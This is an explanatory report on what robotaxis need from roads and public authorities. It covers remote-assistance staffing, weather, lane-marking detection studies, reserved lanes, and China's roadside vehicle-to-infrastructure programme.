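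| Company | Most that remote staff may do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suggest a path; creep at 2 mph to clear a fast lane | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox (Amazon's robotaxis) | Suggest a path | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility (driverless shuttles) | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140, 500 at worst |
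| Motional (robotaxis) | Suggest or approve a path | 300 to the worker, 80 back |
| Nuro (driving systems for other firms) | Give limited guidance | 200 |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give advice | Not disclosed |

Most of the delay figures come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That threshold barely applies to Waymo or Zoox, whose remote staff only suggest a path and do not have to react in time to avoid a crash. It is more relevant to Tesla, which did not disclose its delays.

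None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles send requests for help. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. Those percentages show what kind of help its cars need, but not whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

Waymo's staffing limits how much human help its cars can get. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although some cars are always parked or charging, and about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. If an agent handles one request at a time, the average ride can get less than two minutes of human attention, even if agents are never idle. That is too little for people to be driving the fleet,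 but a car might still need brief help on many of its rides.

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. A California bill would set staffing ratios, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. A suitable ratio depends on how often cars need help and how long each response takes, but the companies withhold those figures. An average is also a poor guide to the staffing needed on a night when hundreds of cars need help at once. Zoox instead takes robotaxis out of service if its remote staff become too busy.

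All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Markey's staff ask whether the worker lacked an American driving licence or was viewing delayed images, but they have no evidence of either. A simpler possibility is that the path was physically clear, so a check designed to prevent collisions would not have rejected it.

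### Different ways of expanding

Waymo, Baidu and Pony.ai map an area, draw a boundary and run a fleet inside it. This takes preparation, but an established service can grow quickly. Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's report on the company's second-quarter results, and added almost 800 in the next three months. It aims to be in 20 cities by the end of the year.

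Pony.ai increasingly expands with other companies' money. Partners buy the cars and pay a licence fee for as long as they run them (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*). Uber and others have committed to more than 4,000 vehicles in total. In Guangzhou and Shenzhen each car now covers its own costs, but Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) notes that this calculation excludes central research, the cost of starting in new cities and expansion abroad. It therefore leaves out much of the cost of fitting a service to a new place, and the company as a whole still loses money.

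Tesla and the British company Wayve want systems that can drive in unfamiliar places with little or no advance mapping. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and considers lidar an unnecessary expense. Wayve trains a neural network to drive from sensor data and offers the system to carmakers, who can sell it wherever they sell cars. If this approach works at Level 4, a company could enter a new town without first mapping every street.

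Tesla's robotaxi service has so far had boundaries too. It started in Austin in June 2025, and by October 2026 its Houston area covered about 250 square miles, according to Lambert. Waymo usually opens a city with around a fifth of that area. But Waymo added almost 250 square miles across five cities in a single week that month, so the mapped approach is not obviously slower once a service exists. Area is a crude measure, because a company can draw a large boundary around very few cars. A system that needs no detailed map still needs testing, depots, field crews and remote staff.

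A third group of companies sells roadside sensors and other road equipment, mostly to governments, so its expansion depends on public budgets. China's industry ministry plans digital upgrades to signals and markings and is still looking for "sustainable business models", according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). A robotaxi company that relied on such equipment could operate only where a city had installed and maintained it, so it has a strong reason to put what it needs in the car.

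Expanding abroad can take longer than opening in another city at home. Waymo is preparing for Toronto now and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028. Pony.ai says it began a ride service in Zagreb in April 2026 and started driverless trials with invited passengers in September. Some obstacles to entering a foreign market would remain even with better roads. One of Pony.ai's vice presidents told Global Times that strict data rules in places such as the European Union raise the cost of entry.

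### Snow, floods and work zones

Operators and their investors or partners have paid for the maps, vehicles, depots and remote staff. Public bodies have issued permits and contributed firefighters' time and help from traffic engineers, who explain local rules. Some have also provided space. Las Vegas's airport has dedicated pick-up zones for autonomous vehicles at two terminals, and Guangzhou has at least one robotaxi stop. These small changes to the surroundings make a working service more convenient. The services also depend on roads, signals and mobile networks that others already maintain.

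The American launches are strong evidence against the narrow enabling claim in cities with mild weather and reasonably maintained streets. Snow is a harder test. A stored map can partly replace the lane markings it covers, but snow also reduces grip and buries the kerb where passengers would get in. Ploughed snow can narrow a lane so much that its mapped position is useless. Heated sensors solve only the car's part of the problem, and someone still has to clear the street, which is a public job in most cities.

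Floods leave the operator with fewer options. A map can store the height of the road surface but not the current depth of the water, and a camera may show only a flat reflection. The operator can keep its cars away from low-lying streets or stop the service, but it cannot improve the drains.

Work zones are more manageable because cars can learn to recognise cones, barriers and temporary signs. Motional's requests for help with stationary obstacles have dropped, which suggests that software can take over some of this work from remote staff. But the car still depends on where a contractor puts the cones and whether the old markings are gone. If road authorities published lane closures in advance, operators could correct their maps before the first car arrived. This would cost far less than rebuilding a junction.

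In all these conditions an operator can protect safety by withdrawing its cars. That may be acceptable for a taxi service with human competitors, but not for people who gave up a car or lost a bus route in the expectation that robotaxis would serve them. Denver's service opened in September, so this winter is its first with paying passengers. How many hours it has to close, and whether it reopens before the ploughs have finished, will be better evidence about the enabling claim than another launch in a warm city.

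## Changing the road itself: markings, signs and separate lanes

Robotaxis depend on many public services, including snow clearing. Road authorities also paint the lines, place the signs and decide who may use each lane. They can make an ordinary road easier for machines to read, or set aside a lane or a whole site for automated vehicles. Better markings usually also help human drivers, but a reserved lane takes space from other road users.

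### How a machine reads a lane line

A camera can pick out a lane line because the paint is brighter than the road beside it. Software searches the image for narrow strips where the brightness rises and falls sharply, joins them into curves and estimates where the lane runs. One common measure of the difference is Weber contrast:

C = (Iₘ − Iₚ) / Iₚ

Here Iₘ is the brightness of the marking and Iₚ is the brightness of the pavement. If a white line has a brightness of 150, its contrast is 2 on dark asphalt with a brightness of 50, but only 0.5 on pale concrete with a brightness of 100. Some American states therefore paint a black stripe after each white dash on concrete roads.

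At night the camera relies on headlights. Glass beads in the paint reflect the light back towards the vehicle (retroreflection), but traffic gradually wears them away. Lidar emits its own light, so darkness matters less, and it can distinguish paint from asphalt by how strongly each laser pulse returns. It also measures height, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes it better than a camera at finding kerbs and road edges where the lines are faint. Radar works better in poor visibility but rarely detects such fine detail.

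Road authorities measure how visible their markings are to human drivers. *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these measurements also predict how well machines can detect the markings. The researchers drove a vehicle with a camera and lidar over nine 100-metre stretches of German motorway by day and by night, on dry and damp surfaces. Retroreflectivity predicted how well markings stood out in camera images at night, and in lidar data when the road was dry or moist. The standard measure of daytime visibility did not reliably predict how well markings stood out to a camera by day, so markings that pass a daytime inspection can still be hard for a camera to detect.

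### What better markings achieve

The most popular proposal is to widen lane lines from 4 inches to 6 (about 10 to 15 centimetres), but the evidence for it is mixed. *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut* (Shaon, Orlova and Jackson, 2024) summarises earlier American tests in which 6-inch tape improved detection on wet roads in daylight. Wider lines also seemed likely to help at higher speeds, and where cracks, glare or the remains of old markings might interfere with detection. The American Traffic Safety Services Association, whose members sell road-safety products, sponsored those tests.

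The Connecticut researchers then ran their own study on a few hundred miles of public road, driving some of it before and after repainting. In each of eight production cars, a camera filmed the dashboard, which showed whether the car had detected the lane. Detection did not appear to be related to the width, colour, contrast or retroreflectivity of the lines, and the cars reliably detected even 3-inch lines. But because of low-resolution video, positioning errors and changes to the construction schedule, only five cars could be fully compared, so the data may have been too poor to reveal a modest effect.

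Wider paint would not solve most of the problems the cars had. Some lost the lane where a line changed from yellow to white or from solid to dashed, where the lane widened, or where an object covered the paint. Cars also mistook a pavement joint and a raised kerb for lane lines.

*Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025), a study for Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), reached a similar conclusion with better measurements. Camera equipment detected most markings adequately, and did better at night with longer dashes and shorter gaps, or with black contrast stripes. In four test cars, however, line width, spacing and contrast made no difference. The cars sometimes lost track of poor-quality lines, and they often drifted into a turn lane or exit ramp where no dotted line continued across the opening.

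These findings can be reconciled because the camera equipment gave results on a scale, while each car either tracked the lane or did not. A stronger image makes no difference to a car that can already follow the lane, though it might in heavy rain. On a dry road with decent paint, a road authority would probably gain more by filling in missing lines than by widening existing ones.

The Minnesota researchers recommended that the department add the missing dotted lines, consider 6-inch markings and keep its paint in good condition. They also recommended lengthening the dashes from 10 to 12.5 feet and shortening the gaps from 40 to 37.5 feet. The pattern would still repeat every 50 feet, so crews could make the change when they next repaint, without resurfacing the road.

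*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production models from three manufacturers. A separate vision system behind the windscreen recorded a confidence level for the lane position.

| Condition of the marking | Share of seconds with low confidence |
|---|---|
| Clear | 8% |
| Faded | 13% |
| Low contrast | 18% |
| Partly or fully covered | 24% |

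None of these differences from clear markings was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for speed, traffic and other conditions. The recordings also come from a collection of difficult drives, so low confidence should be rarer on ordinary trips.

Yang and colleagues mainly studied what each car's display showed the driver. In half of the spells when the vision system had low confidence for at least two seconds, the display never showed that the system had lost the lane. When the driver was not in control during these unreported spells, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when the display and the vision system agreed. Honda's display missed only 10 percent of the spells, while Toyota's missed 50 percent and Hyundai's 54 percent. The Honda sample was small and covered one model, but the gap suggests that manufacturers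 could give drivers much better warnings without any change to the road.

These tests of production cars all involve driver assistance, so they provide little evidence about robotaxis. A faded line that a lane-keeping camera cannot detect may only make a robotaxi rely more on its map and lidar. Better markings would be justified even without robotaxis, mainly because they help the far more numerous cars that people drive, with or without assistance.

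### Signs, signals and work zones

The federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* governs the design and use of American road signs, signals and markings. Its 11th edition, from December 2023, has a part on automated vehicles. According to the Maryland Department of Transportation (2024), this made it the first American regulatory standard to offer guidance on preparing roads for them.

States adopt the manual or publish their own versions. TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the Texas version of this part, is only six pages long. It covers both driver assistance and fully automated driving, but does not require agencies to apply its provisions. It sets no standards for digital equipment, maintenance levels or pavement condition.

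The Texas text suggests 6-inch lines, dotted extensions across ramps and turn lanes, and contrast stripes on pale pavement. Raised reflective studs should supplement paint, not replace it. The text also recommends chevrons in the triangle where an exit leaves the main road, so that an automated vehicle does not mistake this space for a lane.

It should be clear which lane a sign governs. If a slow service road runs beside a motorway, the camera in a vehicle on the motorway may read the service road's speed limit. Agencies should also avoid crowding several messages into one place. They may add machine-readable codes to signs, provided the codes are invisible to people and leave the sign as legible as before. Such codes are close to Floridi's radio signs, but the vehicle still needs a clear view of the sign.

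Traffic signals should hang in consistent positions along a road and have backplates with reflective borders. According to the text, agencies should also consider how fast LED lights refresh. These lights can flicker too quickly for people to notice, but a lit signal may look dark to a camera with a very short exposure.

The advice on work zones is probably the most useful for robotaxis, because a work zone makes the stored map wrong when the markings are also at their worst. Contractors should paint continuous lines where lanes begin to shift and remove old lines as soon as practical. Even a scar left by removed paint can put a vehicle in the wrong position. Cones are easier to detect at night if they are closer together or have wider reflective bands, and a sign should show where the works end. These measures require no new technology, and mostly depend on careful work by the contractor.

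The text's main principle is uniformity. Driving systems have trouble inferring missing information when similar places have different signs and markings. Operators such as Waymo can partly compensate by mapping local peculiarities, but private cars with driver assistance are driven everywhere, and few have such detailed maps.

Connecticut's transport department was wary when federal officials proposed these provisions in 2020. Shaon and colleagues report that it asked for their study partly because only a handful of others supported the draft. The department did not want vehicles to depend on pristine roads it could not afford to maintain, and it wanted any change to help human drivers too. The optional wording meets much of this concern, but it also means carmakers cannot count on finding the recommended markings in every state.

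### Grading roads for automation

European motorway companies have tried to grade roads much as SAE grades vehicles. *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving* (Carreras, Daura and colleagues, 2018), written by employees of motorway operators in Austria and Spain, proposed five classes, now generally known as ISAD.

| Class | What the road provides to automated vehicles | Connection needed |
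|---|---|---|
| E | No digital information | None |
| D | A digital map that includes fixed road signs | Occasional |
| C | Also current speed limits, incidents, warnings and weather | Every few seconds |
| B | Also a live picture of individual vehicles from roadside sensors | Within milliseconds |
| A | Also advice on speed, lane and distance between vehicles | Within milliseconds |

A class applies to a stretch of road, so a busy interchange might have class A while the motorway on either side has class C. The higher classes are meant to give a vehicle information about the road farther ahead. Carreras and colleagues estimated that on-board sensors reach 200 to 300 metres and that roadside data could extend this to 700 or 800 metres, about 20 seconds of driving at motorway speed.

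In 2018 the Austrian operator, ASFINAG, had a 20-kilometre test site near Graz that offered class C support, with radars that could supply some of the data for class B. The Spanish operator was equipping 20 kilometres of the AP-7 with 100 sensors to reach class C. Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving* reports that ASFINAG has since built the classification into its road database as an automated service, and could later use it to upgrade or downgrade stretches of road as conditions change.

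ISAD classifies roads by the information they supply, not by the condition of their surface or paint, so a motorway could have class B radar coverage and invisible lane lines. The classes also do not correspond to levels of vehicle automation. Robotaxis already carry passengers on ordinary city streets that would probably rate D or E, so a low class does not mean that a Level 4 vehicle cannot use a road.

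The readiness index by Italiano and colleagues, which uses weights from a survey of 17 professionals, fills part of this gap because it includes the physical road. The score for each 100-metre segment is

S = 100 × Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ 2wᵢ

where vᵢ is the condition of feature i, from 0 to 2, and wᵢ is its weight. For a simplified example, treat each of the four groups of features as a single feature and use its average weight for Levels 3 and 4. The weights are then 1.1 for markings and signs, 1.5 for maintenance, 0.7 for design and safety features, and 1.7 for detailed maps. A flawless road without a map scores 66 percent, exactly the threshold for "highly likely to be suitable". A neglected road that gets 1 point for markings, 0 for maintenance and 1 for design scores 18 percent without a map and 52 percent with a perfect one.

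Italiano and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that maps raised degraded roads from the lowest class to the middle one. This partly supports the operators' reliance on maps, but it also shows a weakness in the index. Because the formula adds everything up, a good map can offset a missing emergency lane, even though a broken-down lorry would still have nowhere to pull over.

The 66 percent threshold is also arbitrary, because the researchers divided the scale into three equal parts without checking where automated vehicles had difficulty. They propose that roadside transmitters tell vehicles which levels of automation each segment supports. In their simulated roadworks, the transmitters would recommend no automation on the affected segments. Before such messages restrict vehicles, an authority should compare the scores with records of where vehicles lost track of the lane or requested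 remote assistance. The companies hold most of those records, so the authority would need their cooperation.

### Closed sites

Full separation works best where one organisation controls the land. A container terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless carriers in 1993, and the mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in Western Australia in 2008. A fence keeps the public out of such sites, and the owner can train everyone inside, decide who has right of way and stop all traffic when something goes wrong. If a truck gets stuck, the company that chose to automate it bears the cost of the delay.

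Heathrow Airport went further and built a separate track. Since 2011, small driverless pods have linked Terminal 5 with a car park along a guideway of just under 4 kilometres. The system cost about £30 million, or nearly £8 million a kilometre. Pedestrians and ordinary cars cannot enter the track, so the pods did not need the perception software of a modern robotaxi. However, passengers can travel only between a handful of stations.

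Such sites are poor models for a city, where streets have shops and homes along them and people need to cross, stop and turn off.

### Lanes on public motorways

Partial separation is more plausible on motorways because they already have no pedestrians and few junctions. Japan has tried it on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, mainly because the country is short of lorry drivers. ASCE's *Dedicated self driving truck lane to open in Japan* (2024) describes the original plan to reserve a lane for self-driving lorries at night and line it with sensors.

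The lane that opened on 3 March 2025 was less exclusive, because ordinary vehicles could still use it. According to The Japan Times (2025), one of three lanes in each direction gave priority to automated vehicles from 10 p.m. on weekdays until 5 a.m. the next day, along about 100 kilometres between the Surugawan-Numazu and Hamamatsu rest areas. The transport ministry expected the trial to last about a year.

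The lane seems to have been lightly used. The software company Tier IV had completed test runs there with two logistics companies by May 2025 (Awan, 2025, *Tier IV successfully tests autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes*). According to the trade site EVMagz, a consortium led by Toyota Tsusho planned a month of trials in February and March 2026 with one semi-trailer on parts of the Shin-Tomei and an adjoining expressway. That lorry had Level 2 automation, so its driver still had to watch the road. Tests with a few lorries can show whether the lane is practical, but not whether regular freight traffic would justify it.

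The Japanese government is also considering full separation. Its "Autoflow Road" would carry automated freight vehicles on their own roadway, around the clock, at 70 to 80 kilometres an hour. Officials expect such roads to cover 8 to 22 percent of the country's shortage of freight capacity, The Japan Times (2025) reported in August. Officials plan to test vehicles by fiscal 2027 on an unopened section of the Shin-Tomei. By the end of July 2025, 104 companies had joined the project's consortium, according to the transport ministry, MLIT, though joining is a much smaller commitment than paying for the road.

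Michigan chose a more gradual approach on Interstate 94. In 2020 the state announced that it would develop a corridor of about 40 miles (65 kilometres) between Detroit and Ann Arbor with the infrastructure company Cavnue. By 2024 the partners had equipped a pilot section of about 3 miles with roadside sensors and communications. Ordinary cars can still use the lane, so the pilot takes no road space away from anyone, but it also cannot show how traffic would respond to a lane that excluded ordinary cars.

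### When a reserved lane makes traffic worse

Even if paint and signs are cheap, a reserved lane can burden other drivers, who lose the use of it. On a hypothetical motorway with three lanes in one direction, each lane can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, for a total of 6,000. If 5,400 vehicles an hour want to use the road, traffic is heavy but keeps moving.

The authority now reserves one lane for autonomous vehicles, leaving two lanes that can carry 4,000 other vehicles an hour. If 5 percent of the traffic is autonomous, 270 vehicles an hour use the reserved lane and the other 5,130 must use the remaining two. The queue grows by 1,130 vehicles an hour. If each queued vehicle takes up 8 metres, the queue fills both lanes for about 4.5 kilometres after the first hour.

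Let p be the share of traffic that can use the reserved lane. The other vehicles fit into the remaining lanes only if

5,400 × (1 − p) ≤ 4,000

which gives p ≥ 0.26. Until about 26 percent of vehicles are autonomous, the reservation makes traffic worse. At that point the reserved lane carries 1,400 vehicles an hour. To supply them, more than a third of Waymo's entire October fleet would have to pass the same spot every hour.

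When 26 percent of vehicles are autonomous, ordinary drivers are still worse off than before, because their two lanes are completely full, whereas all three lanes were 90 percent full at the start. Their lanes return to 90 percent only when a third of all vehicles are autonomous. Every lane is then 90 percent full, so the road carries the same traffic as it would with no reservation. Reserving a lane helps only if autonomous vehicles do something in it that they could not do elsewhere, such as driving safely closer together.

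Shorter distances between vehicles would let the reserved third lane carry, for example, 3,000 vehicles instead of 2,000. This would not lower the 26 percent threshold, which depends on how many other vehicles have to share the remaining lanes.

On a quieter road, with a total flow of 3,900 vehicles an hour, two lanes can carry all the traffic, so reserving a lane causes no lasting queue even if only one autonomous lorry uses it. This is a good reason to limit a trial to the night, as Japan did. Letting ordinary vehicles into the lane also reduces queues, but the lorries then have to cope with human drivers, which defeats much of the purpose of separating them. Even with a reserved lane, the lorries have to cope with mixed traffic wherever they join or leave it.

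An authority could fill a reserved lane sooner by admitting private cars with driver assistance, which are common enough in some countries. But their drivers are still responsible for the driving, so the lane would no longer keep driverless vehicles separate from cars with drivers.

### Who gains and who has to adapt

Most of the changes that make a road easier to read also help people. Separation has more varied effects.

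| Change | Human drivers | People on foot or bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining lines and removing old ones | Easier to follow the lane, especially at night | Little direct effect |
| Consistent signals with reflective borders | Easier to notice | Safer if fewer drivers miss a red light |
| Cycle lanes behind a physical barrier | May lose road space | More protection for cyclists |
| A reserved motorway lane at busy times | Less room until many vehicles can use it | Little direct effect |
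| Fences and closed crossings | Fewer interruptions if they may still use the road | Longer walks or no access |

Authorities can test new lane markings on drivers before adopting them. For MnDOT's *Examining driver preferences for lane line patterns and widths* (2025), 56 licensed drivers drove through 11 stretches of road with lines of different widths, lengths and contrast styles. Separated cycle lanes are unusual because they benefit both cyclists and autonomous vehicles. According to the Texas text, vertical barriers can make a cycle lane easier for a vehicle's sensors to detect.

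Software may help authorities find hazardous road layouts before anyone crashes. *OD-RASE* (Shimomura, Nambata and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 390 records of layouts that had contributed to crashes, which experts reduced to 11 types of hazardous layout and 10 remedies. A language model then proposed remedies for street photographs, and the researchers discarded proposals that contradicted the experts' scheme. They used the remaining proposals to train a smaller model to suggest remedies for new photographs. Its scores measure how well it agrees with the language model's filtered proposals, not whether the changes would prevent crashes. Most of what engineers know about hazardous layouts comes from human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from those of machines.

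Public authorities can also change how people behave, which may cost less than construction. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how this happened when cars first filled American cities. In the early twentieth century people walked, traded and played in the street, and by custom drivers had to look out for them. As deaths rose, many residents blamed the cars. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit every car to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

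Motoring groups increasingly blamed careless pedestrians. "Jay" was slang for an ignorant country person, so calling people jaywalkers ridiculed them for not knowing how to walk in a city. Safety campaigns spread the term, and schools taught children that streets were for cars. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted traffic rules that restricted where people could cross, and other cities copied them. Norton's account shows that a street can be given over to a new machine largely through law and social pressure, with little construction.

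The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who sat on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, made a similar proposal for self-driving cars in 2018. In response to the worry that a car might not recognise someone on a pogo stick, he suggested that companies work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate, instead of building software for every such case. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in a blog post, *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. Supporters had promised that the cars would eliminate traffic deaths, he wrote, and now the promise seemed to depend on training everyone else to behave differently.

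Ng's request is reasonable if it means only that people should not jump in front of a moving vehicle, which is just as dangerous when a human is driving. But Brooks is right that a company should not rely on pedestrians behaving better to meet its safety claims. Small children, drunk people and people with dementia will not always follow the rules, and a driving system has to allow for them as a careful human driver would.

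Robotaxis have not needed stricter rules for pedestrians so far. Since January 2023, California has barred police from stopping people for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision. Waymo's service in the state has grown greatly since then, even though the law now gives people more freedom to cross the street.

Pressure for restrictions on pedestrians could still come later, because the cars are good at stopping. If pedestrians learn that a robotaxi will always give way, they have less reason to wait for a gap or a green signal. A few such cars on a street would make little difference, but several hundred could spend much of the day waiting for people to cross. Operators, passengers and drivers stuck behind them might then ask for fences or fines. The cars would be working as designed, so the city would have to choose between delaying pedestrians and delaying people in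 vehicles.

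## Roadside sensors and messages to vehicles

A road authority can also use roadside equipment to send vehicles information that their own sensors cannot supply, such as the position of a cyclist behind a parked van or the number of seconds until a light turns green. Engineers call this vehicle-to-infrastructure communication. If autonomous vehicles needed these messages to be safe, the narrow enabling claim would be right, because only public authorities can put sensors and transmitters at every junction. China has tested this kind of communication on the largest scale.

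### One warning from start to finish

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h towards a junction where a parked van hides a cyclist riding out of a side street. Chinese drivers call this kind of surprise *guitantou*, roughly "a ghost sticking its head out". An engineer at the carmaker FAW told a 2025 seminar that roadside systems should deal with these cases, which a vehicle's own sensors struggle to cover (Huanqiu, 2025). Narrow streets make them more common. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Japanese figures in which the rate of deaths and injuries among pedestrians and cyclists was 1.8 times higher on roads narrower than 5.5 metres than on wider ones.

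A lidar unit or camera on a pole at the junction can see over the van. A roadside computer finds the cyclist in the data from each sensor, matches the detections that belong to the same person, and combines them into one position, speed and direction on a map. If wind or a careless installer has turned a camera by half a degree, the computer misplaces a cyclist 60 metres away by half a metre. People also look small from a pole. In recordings from three German junctions, 83 percent of the pedestrians took up only a small part of the image, according to *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026).

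The computer then puts the result into a sensor data sharing message, a standard message that describes road users detected by roadside equipment. A personal safety message would not help here, because it comes from a device that the pedestrian or cyclist carries, and the cyclist in this example has none. A roadside transmitter can broadcast the sensor data sharing message directly to nearby vehicles, or the mobile network can relay it through a server, which usually takes longer.

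The car checks the digital signature to confirm that an authorised transmitter sent the message. It also checks that the message is recent and that the reported position makes sense on the map. The driving system then combines the message with the car's own sensor data and decides whether to brake, slow down or carry on.

Yu and colleagues built a version of this on a university campus in Tokyo, with lidar on the roadside units. When an automated vehicle enters the junction, the roadside computer takes over the driving decisions, rather than only sending warnings, and returns control afterwards. The computer took about 42 milliseconds to make a decision, and the vehicle stopped 8.5 metres short of pedestrians. The vehicle also spent less time waiting than a conventional automated vehicle. A campus has little traffic, so the trial shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail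 on a busy street. Few projects have reached even this stage. According to *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), much recent research with fixed cameras concentrates on predicting what pedestrians intend to do, not on complete warning systems.

### Delay and position error

At 60 km/h a car covers half a metre in 30 milliseconds. The delays below are illustrative.

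| Step | Delay in milliseconds | Distance the car covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside sensor completes its scan | 60 | 1.0 m |
| Roadside computer detects and fuses | 60 | 1.0 m |
| Radio message travels | 30 | 0.5 m |
| Car checks the message and decides | 60 | 1.0 m |
| Brakes take hold | 150 | 2.5 m |
| Total | 360 | 6.0 m |

With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs another 23 metres to stop, or 29 metres in all. If the cyclist comes into view only when the car is 20 metres away, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes instantly. If the roadside sensor detects the cyclist when the car is 45 metres away, the car stops with 16 metres to spare. The early warning therefore gives the car 25 extra metres, far more than the 6 metres lost to the delay.

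Delay does more harm when a vehicle needs to know exactly where something is. A standard from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, requires roadside systems to locate vehicles to within half a metre and detect at least 99 percent of targets. A car travelling at 60 km/h moves half a metre in 30 milliseconds, so a delay of that length alone produces the maximum permitted error. The vehicle receiving the report can correct for this by estimating how far the other car has moved along its path, provided that all the clocks agree. The correction fails if the other driver has just braked or swerved, which is when an accurate position matters most.

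A warning that a cyclist is about to emerge is still useful if the cyclist's reported position is off by half a metre, but the same error matters a great deal to a car steering past the cyclist with a metre of clearance.

### When a car should trust a message

When a message warns a car of a hidden cyclist, a valid signature proves who sent it but not that the cyclist exists. The message is useful because the car's own sensors cannot detect the cyclist, but this also means they cannot confirm the warning.

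Even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings if the danger is rare. Suppose a hidden cyclist is on a collision course in 1 of every 1,000 approaches to a junction. The roadside system detects 99 percent of these cyclists and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other approaches. In 100,000 approaches, it gives 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only 9 percent of its warnings are correct. The 99 percent detection requirement does not prevent this because it limits missed targets, not false alarms.

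Emergency braking at every warning would annoy passengers and cause some rear-end collisions. Slowing from 60 to 40 km/h would delay the car by a second or two, and the car could then stop in about 14 metres, which is short enough if the cyclist appears 20 metres ahead. A driving system can therefore benefit from a message that is probably wrong, as long as its response is mild. The data must be much better if the message is to control the car directly.

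### Why partial coverage pays little

A message helps only when a car with a receiver reaches a junction with sensors and a transmitter. If cars with and without receivers are equally likely to cross equipped junctions, the share of crossings that benefit is the share of cars equipped multiplied by the share of junctions equipped. With 20 percent of cars and 30 percent of junctions equipped, 6 percent of crossings benefit (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Equipping every junction in the city would raise this only to 20 percent.

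Carmakers and cities each have a reason to wait for the other, because radios in cars and transmitters at junctions bring little benefit while either is rare.

Cities can improve on the simple product by choosing carefully which junctions to equip. If the equipped 30 percent of junctions carry 60 percent of the traffic, the share of crossings that benefit doubles to 12 percent. Danger is also unevenly spread. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* found that the rate at which road users came very close to one another varied about tenfold among eight camera locations at the three German junctions. A city with money for a few dozen junctions should start with the most dangerous ones.

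A robotaxi operator can fit a receiver to every car it owns, so the benefit to its fleet depends only on which junctions are equipped to send messages. But the messages become less useful to the operator once its cars can handle those junctions without them.

### China's vehicle-road-cloud programme

China's government has tried to solve the waiting problem by paying for roadside equipment first. Vehicle-road-cloud integration links vehicles and roadside sensors to a city computing platform (the cloud), which pools data for tasks such as signal timing and route advice. In July 2024 five ministries named 20 pilot cities. By July 2026 the cities had installed more than 60,000 devices and served more than 100,000 vehicles, according to ministry figures in Economic Information Daily (2026). 张 (2026) reported in *“车路云一体化”产业链初成* that Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University engineer and the programme's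 best-known advocate, put the length of road with intelligent roadside equipment at about 32,000 kilometres.

Such totals are hard to interpret. A Shanghai operator reported at the end of 2025 that its contracts with two companies covered more than 100,000 connected vehicles, about as many as the ministry later counted in all 20 cities. Either Shanghai accounts for most of the ministry's total, or the operator and the ministry counted different things. A vehicle may also count as served when its screen shows the time left on a red light, even if its driving system never uses the data.

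The most detailed account of results is *2025车路云一体化年终总结* (拾元, 2025), a trade review based on interviews with ten people from industry and universities. Nearly all its figures come from companies that build or run the systems.

| City | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Wuxi | Peak-hour capacity up 17%; jams on core roads 12 minutes shorter | Yang Lei, chairman of Jiangsu Tian'an Zhilian |
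| Beijing | Cooperative emergency braking avoided the obstacle in 100% of tests | Sun Ning, general manager of Beijing Chewang |
| Beijing | About 50% more junctions passed without stopping | Sun Ning |
| Shanghai | Contracts covering more than 100,000 vehicles | Wu Junxian, general manager of Shanghai Cheyun |

Wuxi has the widest coverage, with 6,253 sets of equipment along 5,000 kilometres of road and all of its roughly 4,000 signalled junctions on one network. The 17 percent gain would be valuable if it is real, but messages to cars can hardly explain it, because so few cars can receive them. Better timing of the networked signals is a likelier cause, and would help every driver, including those in old cars. Roadworks, new routes or ordinary changes in traffic also cannot be ruled out without knowing which roads and months Yang compared. The result supports better traffic signals but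 is weak evidence on whether autonomous vehicles need a connection.

Beijing's trials tested messages to cars more directly. The city's demonstration zone worked with 15 carmakers on two functions. In the first, a roadside warning triggers emergency braking. Sun reports a success rate of 100 percent, but the value of that figure depends on how many tests there were, how hard they were, and how often the system braked unnecessarily, none of which it shows.

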